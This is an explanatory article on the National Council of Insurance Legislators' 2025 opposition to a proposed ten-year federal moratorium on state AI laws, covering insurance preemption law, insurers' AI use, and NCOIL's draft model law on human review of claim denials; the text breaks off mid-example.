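# The National Council of Insurance Legislators' opposition to the 2025 federal AI moratorium

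## State insurance regulation and NCOIL's part in it

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) is an association of American state lawmakers who write insurance law. In June 2025 its officers objected to a provision in the House-passed federal budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws specific to artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The Senate struck the provision on 1 July. NCOIL later drafted a model law on insurers' use of AI, protested against a December 2025 executive order aimed at state AI laws, and adopted a resolution in April 2026. It was one of many opponents of federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It had a particular interest because insurance is an unusual industry, one that the states have regulated for most of American history with little federal involvement.

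In each state, the legislature passes insurance statutes and an official usually called the insurance commissioner enforces them. The facts behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Forsyth et al* (1999) give an example. Nevada's legislature had passed an Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which let the commissioner charge an insurer with violations and order it to stop. When the state investigated the health insurer Humana over discounts it had allegedly hidden from policyholders, the company settled with the commissioner and paid a $50,000 fine. Nevada's legislators had patterned most of the act on a model law, a draft statute that an outside body offers to all the states.

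### NCOIL and the NAIC

NCOIL has written model laws since its founding in 1969. All 50 states are automatically members, and most of the legislators who represent them sit on insurance or financial committees at home. NCOIL's *History & Purpose* lists preserving state jurisdiction over insurance among the organization's main tasks. InsuranceNewsNet's *NCOIL members fight for lead role in insurance regulation* reports that dues were $20,000 a year and that 32 states paid them in 2022. States differ in how they choose their representatives. In North Dakota, the chairman of the Legislative Council appoints two members of each house after consulting the insurance commissioner, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *National Conference of Insurance Legislators* page.

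Under NCOIL's *Articles of Organization & Bylaws*, only legislators from dues-paying states can hold office, and an officer who leaves the legislature loses the post. The five officers are a president, a vice president, a treasurer, a secretary and the immediate past president. Insurance Journal's *NCOIL Names New Officers at Annual Meeting* (2023) reported that the officers for 2024 came from Texas, New York, Minnesota, Louisiana and Arkansas. The officers sit on an Executive Committee with up to four legislators from each dues-paying state and the chairs of NCOIL's standing committees.

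Legislators are a minority at NCOIL's meetings. NCOIL (2025) counted 408 participants at its spring meeting that April, including 85 legislators from 32 states and eight insurance commissioners. Industry representatives and consumer advocates also take part, and an NCOIL brochure lists insurers and trade groups such as Chubb and AHIP, the health insurers' association. Critics have long objected to these ties. The Consumer Federation of America (2003) found that 23 of 57 NCOIL legislators worked in insurance or did business with the industry, though that count is too old to describe the current membership.

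A model law needs a sponsor, who can be any state legislator who has attended at least one NCOIL conference. The sponsor must submit the text at least 30 days before a meeting. If the text is late, the committee needs a two-thirds vote to consider it and another two-thirds vote to pass it. According to NCOIL's handbook (2025), legislators must also discuss a topic at two more meetings after its introduction before they vote. NCOIL meets three times a year, so a proposal introduced in April can reach a vote in November at the earliest. The committee can vote at the second meeting instead if nobody opposes the model and 75% of the committee's members agree to the earlier vote.

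A committee can pass a text submitted on time by a simple majority of the members present, and no state may cast more than four votes. The text then goes to the Executive Committee, whose approval makes it the "official NCOIL position". Every five years the original committee reviews the model law and can renew it, amend it or let it lapse. A model has no force in a state until the legislature enacts it, and each legislature may rewrite or ignore it.

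The bylaws also allow the officers to make temporary decisions for NCOIL between meetings, pending the Executive Committee's approval. A statement the officers issue in June, between the spring and summer meetings, therefore has less authority within NCOIL than a resolution both committees have passed.

Newcomers easily confuse NCOIL with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC. It also drafts model laws, including the one that Nevada copied. Its members cannot vote on bills, but they can examine insurers' files and issue guidance under existing statutes. NCOIL's members are legislators, who can pass laws but do not have those regulatory powers. The two bodies often disagree, and NCOIL describes part of its purpose as asserting the prerogative of legislators to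 make insurance policy. They have generally agreed, however, in opposing federal intervention in insurance.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act and reverse preemption

Ordinarily a federal statute overrides any conflicting state law, but Congress made an exception for insurance. In 1869 the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce, which left regulation of the industry almost entirely to the states. In 1944, however, the Court held in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that an insurer doing business across state lines was engaged in interstate commerce and was subject to federal antitrust law. Congress feared that the decision would undermine state regulation, so it passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945.

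The central provision, 15 U.S.C. 1012(b), bars courts from reading an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance". Lawyers call this reverse preemption because the state law prevails over the federal one.

A court applying this provision first asks whether the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. If it does, federal law controls. The states' protection is weaker than a constitutional guarantee because Congress granted it by statute and can pass another statute that clearly withdraws it. In *Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court described the provision as, in effect, a "clear-statement rule".

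If the federal statute is general, the court considers the purpose of the state law, which was the issue in *Fabe*. An Ohio court had ordered the liquidation of an insolvent insurer, and the United States claimed more than $10.7 million from the estate. A federal statute put the government's claims first, but Ohio's statute put them fifth, behind administrative costs, some wages, policyholders and general creditors. NCOIL and the NAIC filed briefs supporting Ohio.

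The Court held, by five votes to four, that a law qualifies if its "end, intention, or aim" is to adjust, manage or control the business of insurance, and that paying claims under a policy is part of that business. Ohio could therefore rank policyholders and the costs of the liquidation ahead of the federal government. It could not do the same for employees and general creditors, because the Court found their connection to insurance too tenuous. Since courts will divide a single statute in this way, a state AI law that covers employers, lenders and insurers probably has a weaker claim to protection than one that covers only insurers.

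*Humana* is the leading case on the remaining issue, which is how the federal statute would affect the state law. Humana's policyholders were supposed to pay 20% of their hospital bills and the insurer 80%. Because of the alleged secret discounts, however, a patient might pay $1,000 on a $5,000 bill while the insurer paid only $550. The policyholders sued under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, which allows triple damages. Humana argued that the suit would impair Nevada's system of remedies.

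The U.S. Supreme Court held that to "invalidate" a law is to make it ineffective, generally without providing a replacement, and that to "supersede" it is to replace it with a substitute rule. "Impair" is broader. A federal statute impairs state insurance law if it directly conflicts with that law, frustrates a declared state policy or interferes with the state's administrative regime. The Court cited the NAIC's brief for this definition. RICO did none of these things, because it prohibited conduct that Nevada already prohibited. The justices unanimously allowed the suit to proceed and noted that Nevada had not filed a brief objecting to it.

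Under *Humana*, insurers cannot use the McCarran-Ferguson Act as a general shield against federal law. But the decision's definitions help the states against a federal ban on enforcement. A ban that stops a state from applying its insurance law, without putting a federal rule in its place, comes very close to the Court's definition of "invalidate". The harder question would be whether such a ban "specifically relates" to insurance.

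### How insurers use AI

Insurers use AI in most of the decisions that state insurance law governs. It helps them sort customers into rating classes for pricing. Some insurers also use it to automate approvals and denials in underwriting, the decision whether to offer coverage and on what terms. Claims departments use it to evaluate photographs of damage, suggest settlement amounts and flag possible fraud. Health insurers also use it for prior authorization, the requirement that a patient's plan approve a treatment before paying for it.

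The best figures on insurers' use of AI come from four surveys that state regulators ran through the NAIC. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiles the results. The last three columns below give the share of responding insurers that were using, planning or exploring AI for each purpose.

| Line of insurance | Survey year | Insurers responding | Using, planning or exploring AI | Claims | Underwriting | Rating or pricing |
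|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 31% | 40% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 62% | 46% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | – | – | – |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 54% | – | 63% |

The health total comes from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, in which Michael Humphreys (2025), Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, counted 86 of the 93 companies as using, planning or exploring AI. NAIC (2025) said in its press release that 84% were already using it. Cole and colleagues apply the 84% to the wider group, which looks like a slip. The table leaves out their breakdown for life insurers because they list 128 companies using or considering AI in marketing, but only 94 using or considering it at all.

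These percentages are a rough guide. The surveys went mainly to large insurers, and the auto figures are from 2021. The life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method, as AI, while the auto and home surveys did not. Insurers listed as "exploring" AI may also be doing very little with it. Although 63% of health insurers are counted under pricing and plan design, Humphreys found none using AI in production to calculate rating factors.

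Prior authorization has caused the most public concern. Humphreys recorded 52 companies in the individual health plan market using or considering AI to approve requests, and nine using or considering it to deny them. Still, in slides for an NCOIL audience in July, Carroll (2025) cited a survey in which 61% of physicians said they were concerned that AI was increasing denials or would do so. The survey did not measure how many denials AI has caused. Carroll also cited a finding by the health research group KFF that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, appealed only 11.7% of denials but won 81.7% of those appeals. If so, many wrong denials probably go unchallenged, whether or not AI was involved.

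Cole and colleagues describe a lawsuit accusing Cigna of using an algorithm to reject claims without a physician's review, and another alleging that State Farm's software led it to treat Black homeowners' claims differently.

### State rules in spring 2025

Most of the law that applied to these practices in spring 2025 did not mention AI. State statutes typically require that property and casualty rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In insurance law, unfair discrimination means treating people differently in ways that their risk does not justify or that the law forbids. Other statutes prohibit deceptive trade practices and set standards for investigating and paying claims. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, an NAIC brief (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), presents the regulators' view that these duties apply whether a human, an algorithm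 or an outside vendor makes the decision.

The model bulletin that NAIC (2023) adopted that December is based on the same view. State insurance departments can issue it under their existing powers. It states that the old statutes already cover decisions made with AI, and it sets out what the department expects of insurers. Each insurer should keep a written program for its AI systems, with senior managers responsible for it, and test its models for errors and bias. It should tell affected consumers that it uses AI. It should also check the systems and data it buys from other companies and, where possible, secure a contractual right to audit them. In an investigation, examiners may ask for the written program and for information about any particular model and its results.

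The bulletin spread quickly, from Alaska, the first to adopt it, in February 2024 to 23 states and the District of Columbia by 18 March 2025, when Wisconsin adopted it (NAIC, 2026). Its effect is less clear. It sets no testing schedule or numerical standard of fairness, and in May 2025 the law firm Holland & Knight wrote on Mondaq that it had not yet seen significant enforcement. That month the NAIC was asking for comments on whether to go further and write a model law.

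A few states had their own rules. In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's insurance department said insurers should not use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that the model or data source is not based on a protected characteristic such as race. California enacted a human review requirement the same year, under which only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

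Colorado had gone furthest. Its Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. The state's insurance division started with life insurers. From November 2023, its regulation required them to set up a governance system to check whether their data and models discriminated by race, and to correct any unfair discrimination they found. The regulation did not cover auto and health insurers until October 2025. In 2024 Colorado had also passed a general law on "high-risk" AI, then due to take effect in February 2026. That law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the insurance rules.

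The Colorado and California statutes were plainly exposed to a federal ban on AI-specific state law because they name algorithms. The older statutes on rates, trade practices and claims were much less exposed. It was less clear whether such a ban would cover the model bulletin, which is about AI but draws all its authority from laws that never mention AI.

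## The ten-year moratorium, NCOIL's objection and the Senate vote, May to July 2025

The moratorium was a small part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill containing President Trump's tax and spending program. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 13 May 2025, and the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium before the vote, but the Rules Committee rejected her attempt, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

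### What section 43201(c) would have barred

Section 43201 would also have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) of the House-passed text would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still pass such laws, but she thought they were unlikely to if they could not enforce them.

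For insurance, the most important term was "automated decision system". It covered software based on AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling if it produced a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A program that assigns drivers to rating classes fits that description even if its statistical methods are decades old. The law firm Goodwin expected the definition to affect the oversight of insurance, among other sectors (*House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025). The NAIC feared that the bill's definitions would cover calculations in "millions if not hundreds of millions of Excel spreadsheets".

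There were two exceptions. States could still enforce a provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added this exception shortly before the vote, and it would seldom have helped insurance commissioners, who mostly rely on fines and orders. The other exception protected a law that met three conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline procedures such as licensing in a way that made AI easier to adopt.
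2. It imposed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, performance, data handling or documentation. A requirement was acceptable if federal law imposed it, or if a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on other systems with comparable functions.
3. Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all three.

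### How the ban would have applied to insurance

Suppose an auto insurer's pricing model charges some drivers more than their risk justifies, and the state insurance commissioner orders the company to stop using it under an ordinary statute against unfairly discriminatory rates. The state has a good argument that the moratorium does not apply, because the statute does not mention AI and also covers rates that an actuary calculates by hand. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, took this view of general consumer protection laws. He told a House hearing that if they did not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that". R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* found support for the same reading in the moratorium's language on generally applicable laws.

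The insurer could answer that an order to withdraw a model plainly restricts the model. If a court agreed, the state would need the exception, and the rate statute does not meet its first condition because it is meant to protect policyholders, not to promote AI. Read literally, the exception protects almost no general law. A court might well reject that reading, because it would leave the words about generally applicable laws with very little purpose, but the state could not be sure. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, gave a similar warning about California's privacy law in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025): "We can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way".

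The moratorium would almost certainly cover a statute written for insurers' algorithms, such as Colorado's 2021 law, which names algorithms and predictive models. The state could not easily claim that the law treats AI like other methods, because the moratorium's definition of automated decision systems already includes statistical modeling and data analytics, and few comparable systems fall outside it.

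Reverse preemption under the McCarran-Ferguson Act might have saved the Colorado law, because the moratorium did not mention insurance. The NAIC made this argument in a footnote to its letter of 4 June to Senate leaders. The NAIC called the moratorium a law of general applicability that would "seemingly invalidate, impair, or supersede" state laws on insurers' use of AI, and concluded that those state laws would remain in effect. The Colorado law, which was aimed only at insurers' algorithms, was among the statutes most exposed to the moratorium's text but had the best claim to protection under McCarran-Ferguson. Colorado's general law on high-risk AI was just as exposed and had a much weaker claim.

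The NAIC's argument looks strong for insurance-only statutes, but the NAIC presented it only as the basis for a possible court challenge. Courts might have had to classify state laws one by one, or provision by provision, as the Supreme Court did in *Fabe*. Meanwhile, an insurer in Colorado would not have known whether it still had to test its models, and a commissioner who penalized the insurer could have lost the case years later. The NAIC warned that insurers might delay investments while they waited. It asked the Senate either to reject the moratorium or to explicitly exempt state regulation of insurers' AI, which suggests it did not want to depend on winning in court.

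### The NCOIL officers' statement

NCOIL's officers responded to the House-passed bill on 16 June with a short press release. They expressed concern that "some of the proposed changes" would "disrupt the overall markets that we oversee" (NCOIL, 2025). They then discussed two subjects, the first of which was unrelated to AI.

It concerned the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, where people can buy their own health insurance. The bill would have changed how the marketplaces verify eligibility and re-enroll customers. It would also have resumed federal payments to insurers for reducing some customers' out-of-pocket costs. It did not extend the enhanced tax credits that lowered premiums. The officers asked for a consumer education program and better communication about these changes, to prevent "significant turmoil to our states".

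NAIC (2025) had raised the same three issues in a letter to congressional leaders on 29 May and asked for much more. It wanted Congress to drop the verification and re-enrollment changes or make them optional for state-run marketplaces, extend the tax credits, and delay the payments to insurers by at least a year. It noted that nearly 11 million of the 24 million marketplace customers had relied on automatic re-enrollment for 2025.

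NCOIL's officers wrote that the moratorium would "wrongly curtail our ability as state legislators" to protect constituents. They argued that constituents had been asking for protection against "the current unknowns surrounding AI" and could not wait ten years for a state response. They also argued that the coming years were an excellent opportunity for the states to serve as "laboratories of democracy", a common phrase for states trying out different policies and learning from the results.

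The officers were defending their power to legislate, and state lawmakers who work on housing or education could have made the same argument. They gave no example of an insurer misusing AI, did not discuss the bill's definitions or exceptions, and did not ask for an insurance exemption. The release mentions McCarran-Ferguson only in the standard description of NCOIL at its foot. NCOIL was already preparing a more specific policy, since its draft model law on insurers' use of AI is dated the next day.

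Press reports made the objection sound more specific to insurance than it was. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Rejects Proposed Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that, according to NCOIL, a ban on state regulation would "disrupt the overall markets". In the release, the phrase refers to the bill's changes as a whole. NCOIL's *Newsletter* (2025) later used "disruption" for the changes to health coverage. The officers counted the moratorium among the disruptive changes but never explained how it would disrupt an insurance market.

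NCOIL probably misdated its own statement when it recalled in December 2025 what it had "said in May" about the moratorium (NCOIL, 2025). The link it provided leads to a file in its June 2025 folder, and Insurance Journal, writing on 18 June, dated the statement to Monday, 16 June. *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* (Tabin, 2025) provides weaker evidence, as it names several groups that opposed the moratorium as of 21 May and does not include NCOIL. No separate May statement has come to light, nor has any NCOIL letter to Congress about the moratorium. As far as the public record shows, the officers objected through a press release.

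### Other insurance groups

The NAIC's letter of 4 June was more detailed and went directly to the senators in charge of the bill. It covered the definitions and the legal uncertainty, as well as the everyday work of insurance departments. Regulators review the models that insurers use to set rates, partly to make sure that premiums are neither inadequate nor excessive. The NAIC argued that the moratorium could disrupt those reviews just as insurers were relying more on predictive models.

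Two smaller industry groups took the same side. The American InsurTech Council, which works on insurance technology policy, objected within days of the House vote. ThinkAdvisor reported that Scott Harrison, one of the council's principals, wanted Congress to exempt insurers' AI from any law limiting state AI regulation. The council later said it "strongly opposes" the moratorium, which it thought would leave "a dangerous vacuum in oversight". On 16 June, the day of NCOIL's statement, the National Association of Professional Insurance Agents (PIA) asked Senate leaders in a letter to remove the moratorium or exempt insurance, because it said the states already regulated the industry appropriately (PIA, 2025).

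Insurance Journal reported in a headline that the "insurance industry" rejected the moratorium, but its article quoted no insurer or insurers' trade group. Four associations represent most of the U.S. insurance industry: the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), AHIP for health insurers, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) for property and casualty insurers. They said so in a joint letter to NCOIL about its model law that July (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC, 2025). None of the four appears to have taken a public position on the moratorium. In PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance trade groups evaluate Trump's tax bill* (2025), NAMIC praised a proposed tax on investors who fund lawsuits, while PIA criticized the moratorium.

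The large insurers had reasons to stay out of the argument. They did not much like new AI rules. In April, NAMIC had complained that "unfounded notions" about AI and big data were driving new policy on insurance pricing (Hilton, 2025, *NAMIC*). But insurers also depended on the state system that the moratorium would have unsettled. It is unclear which mattered more to them, and their silence should not count as support for either side.

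### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies from following fifty different sets of AI rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 9 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and a large coalition of mostly state and local chambers counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced at the state and local level that year. No insurance trade group signed it. The coalition argued that state rules would limit the products available even in states that had chosen not to regulate, because companies that want to sell one product nationwide would build it to satisfy the states with rules. It said small businesses would suffer most, and cited a Chamber report in which 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and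 that "a patchwork of 50 states" was unacceptable.

The concern about spillovers is serious, but it supports a national standard, which the moratorium did not contain. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state of Tennessee had passed a law protecting artists from AI imitations, said Congress should not call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace the state ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his article.

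Obernolte thought Congress had to act in the opposite order. He said that state legislators feel "a creative ownership" over their laws and had already held up a federal privacy law, and that they would obstruct a national AI law in the same way if states passed AI laws first. His explanation of why Congress stalls is plausible, but the bill did not require Congress to pass anything during the ten years, and the states would have had to stop enforcing their laws immediately.

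The patchwork argument is also weaker for insurance than for most industries. An insurer operating in thirty states must already follow thirty sets of rules on rates and claims, and most of those would probably have survived the moratorium. The NAIC's model bulletin had made AI guidance fairly similar across about half the states. The main exceptions were states such as Colorado and New York, which had gone further.

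### Broadband money and the Senate vote

Senate Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium through reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars "extraneous" matter from such a bill, and a ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with the budget on its own. Their text, released on 5 June, therefore linked the ban to federal spending through a program that gives states money to build broadband networks.

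The securities regulators' association NASAA (2025) explained the change in a letter to congressional leaders on 10 June. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years to be eligible for the grants. The definitions were the same as in the House bill. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* noted that the Senate text called the enforcement halt a "temporary pause".

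The new version would probably have weakened the reverse-preemption argument. A state that accepted the money would have agreed to stop enforcing its own insurance law, so the federal government could say it had not overridden anything. The NAIC sent its letter the day before the Senate released this text. NCOIL's officers issued their statement 11 days after the release but discussed only the House bill.

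Senate Republicans later revised the provision to limit its effect on broadband funds, but people still disagreed about whether a state could lose access to larger sums, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, allowed the provision to stay in the bill. In a final attempt at compromise, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Blackburn to cut the ban from ten years to five, but she withdrew her support before the vote. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*. The budget bill became law without it on 4 July, as GovInfo's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) records. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cited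 an estimate by the consumer group Public Citizen that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws.

Senators disliked the idea less than the margin suggests. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributed the result to how the drafters had shaped the provision to fit the reconciliation rules. Cruz promised to bring the proposal back.

Several groups could claim some credit for the moratorium's defeat. In September 2025, the NAIC's officers wrote in Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* that their letter had "helped defeat" it. They offered no evidence beyond the outcome. They acknowledged that the NAIC had joined a "mountain of concerns" from others, but did not mention NCOIL.

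Even less evidence connects NCOIL's statement with the vote. NCOIL issued it two weeks before the vote, but 40 state attorneys general and the National Conference of State Legislatures, a much broader association of state lawmakers, had been objecting since May. The Commerce Committee's list of ten opponents includes that association but not NCOIL. Cantwell sorted the threatened state laws into six categories, including privacy, political advertising and sexually explicit deepfakes, but none was about insurance. No senator appears to have cited NCOIL's statement as a reason for voting against the moratorium.

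## NCOIL's draft model law on insurers' use of AI, June to November 2025

Erik Dilan, a New York assemblyman, and Forrest Bennett, an Oklahoma representative, sponsored NCOIL's draft model law on insurers' use of AI. The draft is dated 17 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate struck the moratorium. If the moratorium had become law, a state that enacted the model would have been in the same legal position as Colorado with its 2021 law on insurers' algorithms.

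### What the draft required

In its newsletter, NCOIL (2025) called the draft "narrowly tailored" because it dealt only with claims, not pricing or underwriting. Within claims, however, the draft applied to every line of insurance, and its definitions covered much more than AI. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines an algorithm as "a clearly specified mathematical process for computation" that uses rules to give prescribed results. This definition includes a program that subtracts a deductible from a repair bill.

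The draft's central provision requires a "qualified human professional" to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim. The term means a person whom the state's insurance code authorizes to adjust or deny claims and who has authority over the claim in question. That person need not be a doctor, even if the dispute is about medical necessity, so the draft is weaker on this point than California's 2024 law.

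Before deciding whether to "adjust or deny" a claim, the professional must:

1. analyze the facts and the policy terms "independently of any system or algorithm";
2. review the accuracy of anything the software produced;
3. conduct any review of an earlier decision on the claim by another qualified professional.

A separate clause bars software from serving as the "sole basis" for deciding whether to adjust or deny a claim. "Adjust" can mean changing the amount of a payment, but insurers also use it for the whole process of investigating and settling a claim. Under the wider meaning, a person would have to examine even claims the insurer intends to pay in full, which would end automatic approvals. The sponsors probably did not intend that, since the central provision mentions only denials.

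The insurer must record who denied the claim, the date and time, and the reasons, including any information that came from software. In August 2025, a representative of the Association for Clinical Oncology told state regulators about reports that algorithms had denied hundreds of thousands of claims at an average of 1.2 seconds per review. Time-stamped records would help an examiner notice when an employee signs off on denials too quickly to have analyzed the claims independently.

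The draft requires every denial notice to give the claimant a contact and a process for getting information about the decision, and to state that software was not the sole basis for the denial. *Working in Two Mediums, NAIC Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, says insurers would have to explain to consumers that AI was used. The draft does not require this, and an insurer that relied heavily on AI could send the same statement as one that used none.

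Insurers that use such software must describe it in their claims manuals and explain how they comply with the law. The state's insurance commissioner must write rules to carry out the act and may check compliance through market conduct examinations, in which regulators inspect how an insurer treats its customers. The draft contains no penalties and does not give claimants a right to sue, so enforcement would depend on the commissioner's existing powers.

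### The Florida bill

Dilan and Bennett, both Democrats, took nearly all of this from a Florida bill by Republican state senator Jennifer Bradley. The definitions and duties in Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025) match the draft's almost word for word. Bradley wanted to protect consumers from "unaccountable algorithms" while leaving room for innovation, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate looks into AI's influence on insurance decisions* (2025). The Senate's insurance committee backed her bill unanimously in March, but it died in an appropriations committee on 16 June, the day before the date on NCOIL's draft, according to Florida Senate's *CS/SB 794* (2025).

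The NCOIL sponsors changed Florida's language so that denial notices would give only a point of contact instead of identifying the person who made the decision. Their draft also required regulators to write rules, which Florida's bill had only allowed.

Bradley refiled the bill on 15 October 2025, as Florida Senate's *SB 202* (2026) shows, and Representative Hillary Cassel, another Republican, filed a House version in November. According to Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026), House members extended Cassel's bill to workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations, and stated explicitly that software could help process claims and recommend denials. They also limited human review to denials and reduced payments, which removed the ambiguity over "adjust". Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 527* (2026) has the word "algorithms" in its title, but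 a later revision, the House's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), removed it.

The House passed the bill 108–0 on 5 March 2026. Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, opposed it (AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026*). It died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March (Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). Bradley's own bill died the same day in the insurance committee that had unanimously approved its predecessor.

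### NCOIL's comment to the NAIC

The NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025) opened a consultation that May on a possible model law. It described the 2023 model bulletin as an important first step, "but not the last step". The NAIC had received 33 letters by the 30 June deadline. Some respondents wanted a model law that would bring uniformity, protect consumers and deal with outside vendors. Others wanted regulators to concentrate on getting more states to adopt the bulletin.

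NCOIL wrote in a letter dated 30 June that AI was "evolving so rapidly that legislative attempts around it might be difficult to keep pace". Opponents quoted this sentence for months. Two weeks before the letter, NCOIL's officers had insisted that constituents could not wait ten years for the states to respond.

NCOIL sent its draft model act to the NAIC with the same comments, Carlton Fields reported, so the sentence does not mean that NCOIL opposed legislation. A legislator can reasonably believe that AI statutes will become outdated quickly and still want the states to write them. The remark is harder to reconcile with the draft itself, which would have written three technical definitions into statute.

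### The trade groups' letter and the Chicago meeting

On 16 July, the day before NCOIL's committee met in Chicago, the four large insurance associations (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, and NAMIC) sent their joint letter. They called a model law "premature", quoted NCOIL's sentence about keeping pace, and pointed out that the draft came from a bill that had failed in Florida. They argued that existing insurance law already applied whatever tools an insurer used. They wrote that before taking any official action, the committee should identify risks in each line of insurance that current law did not cover. They said it should also consider whether to regulate harmful outcomes instead of the use of AI.

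Asking for specific risks was fair, because the draft applied the same procedure to a denied cancer treatment and a denied windshield repair, and the sponsors' evidence was mostly about health insurance. But gaps in the law are hard to document when claimants do not know how an insurer reached its decision. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, offered another answer in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, saying that people could call any work on AI premature indefinitely because the technology keeps changing.

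NCOIL (2025) described the Chicago session on 17 July as an "introductory discussion". Taylor Walker, an NAIC staff member, gives a fuller account in the September minutes of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). The sponsors said that several states were considering or passing laws because of concern about unchecked AI in health claims and prior authorization. The trade groups repeated their objections. The American Medical Association supported the model, citing denials that involved little or no human oversight, and several other groups also saw a need for a model law.

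State regulators were divided too. At the September meeting, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, thought it was too early for an NAIC model law, while Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, wanted insurance regulators to act before other state or federal bodies did. The recent moratorium fight gave Conway's argument some support, because Congress has less to displace when states have few AI rules.

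### The American InsurTech Council's alternative

The American InsurTech Council, which had opposed the moratorium, at first agreed with the large trade groups about model laws. In August its co-founder Scott Harrison told the NAIC that it was too early to consider one. By 30 October the council was offering NCOIL its own model law. J.P. Wieske, another co-founder, later explained that the council expected states to introduce bad AI laws and thought an interim step made sense. He also told legislators that AI had written the first three drafts, which he then edited.

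The proposal would turn much of the NAIC's model bulletin into statute. The American InsurTech Council's *An Act on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2025) would require each insurer to keep a written program for its AI systems, with risk management policies, internal controls and documentation, overseen by the board of directors or a designated committee. Every year an officer would sign a certification that the insurer complied with the act, regularly assessed its systems for problems such as bias, and obeyed existing laws on unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices. The insurance department could examine the insurer and impose the penalties already in the state's insurance code.

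Unlike NCOIL's draft, the proposal covered pricing, underwriting and customer service as well as claims. It did not require a person to review any particular decision. In its cover letter, the American InsurTech Council (2025) argued that separate AI rules for claims could conflict with existing state claims and discrimination laws, leaving insurers and regulators unsure which applied.

The council's plan would add only modest requirements for an insurer that already followed the bulletin. Wieske said he did not think it was "a huge step". The plan mainly added an officer's signature and a firmer legal basis, which would matter most in states that seldom issue bulletins. Wieske told legislators that insurers would have to disclose their use of AI to consumers, but the text mentions only "communication with stakeholders".

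### A duplicate claim under both texts

Wieske argued against NCOIL's draft using the example of a clinic that bills a health insurer twice for one office visit. Both claims show the same patient, doctor, date and procedure code. The insurer pays one, and its software automatically rejects the other as a duplicate.

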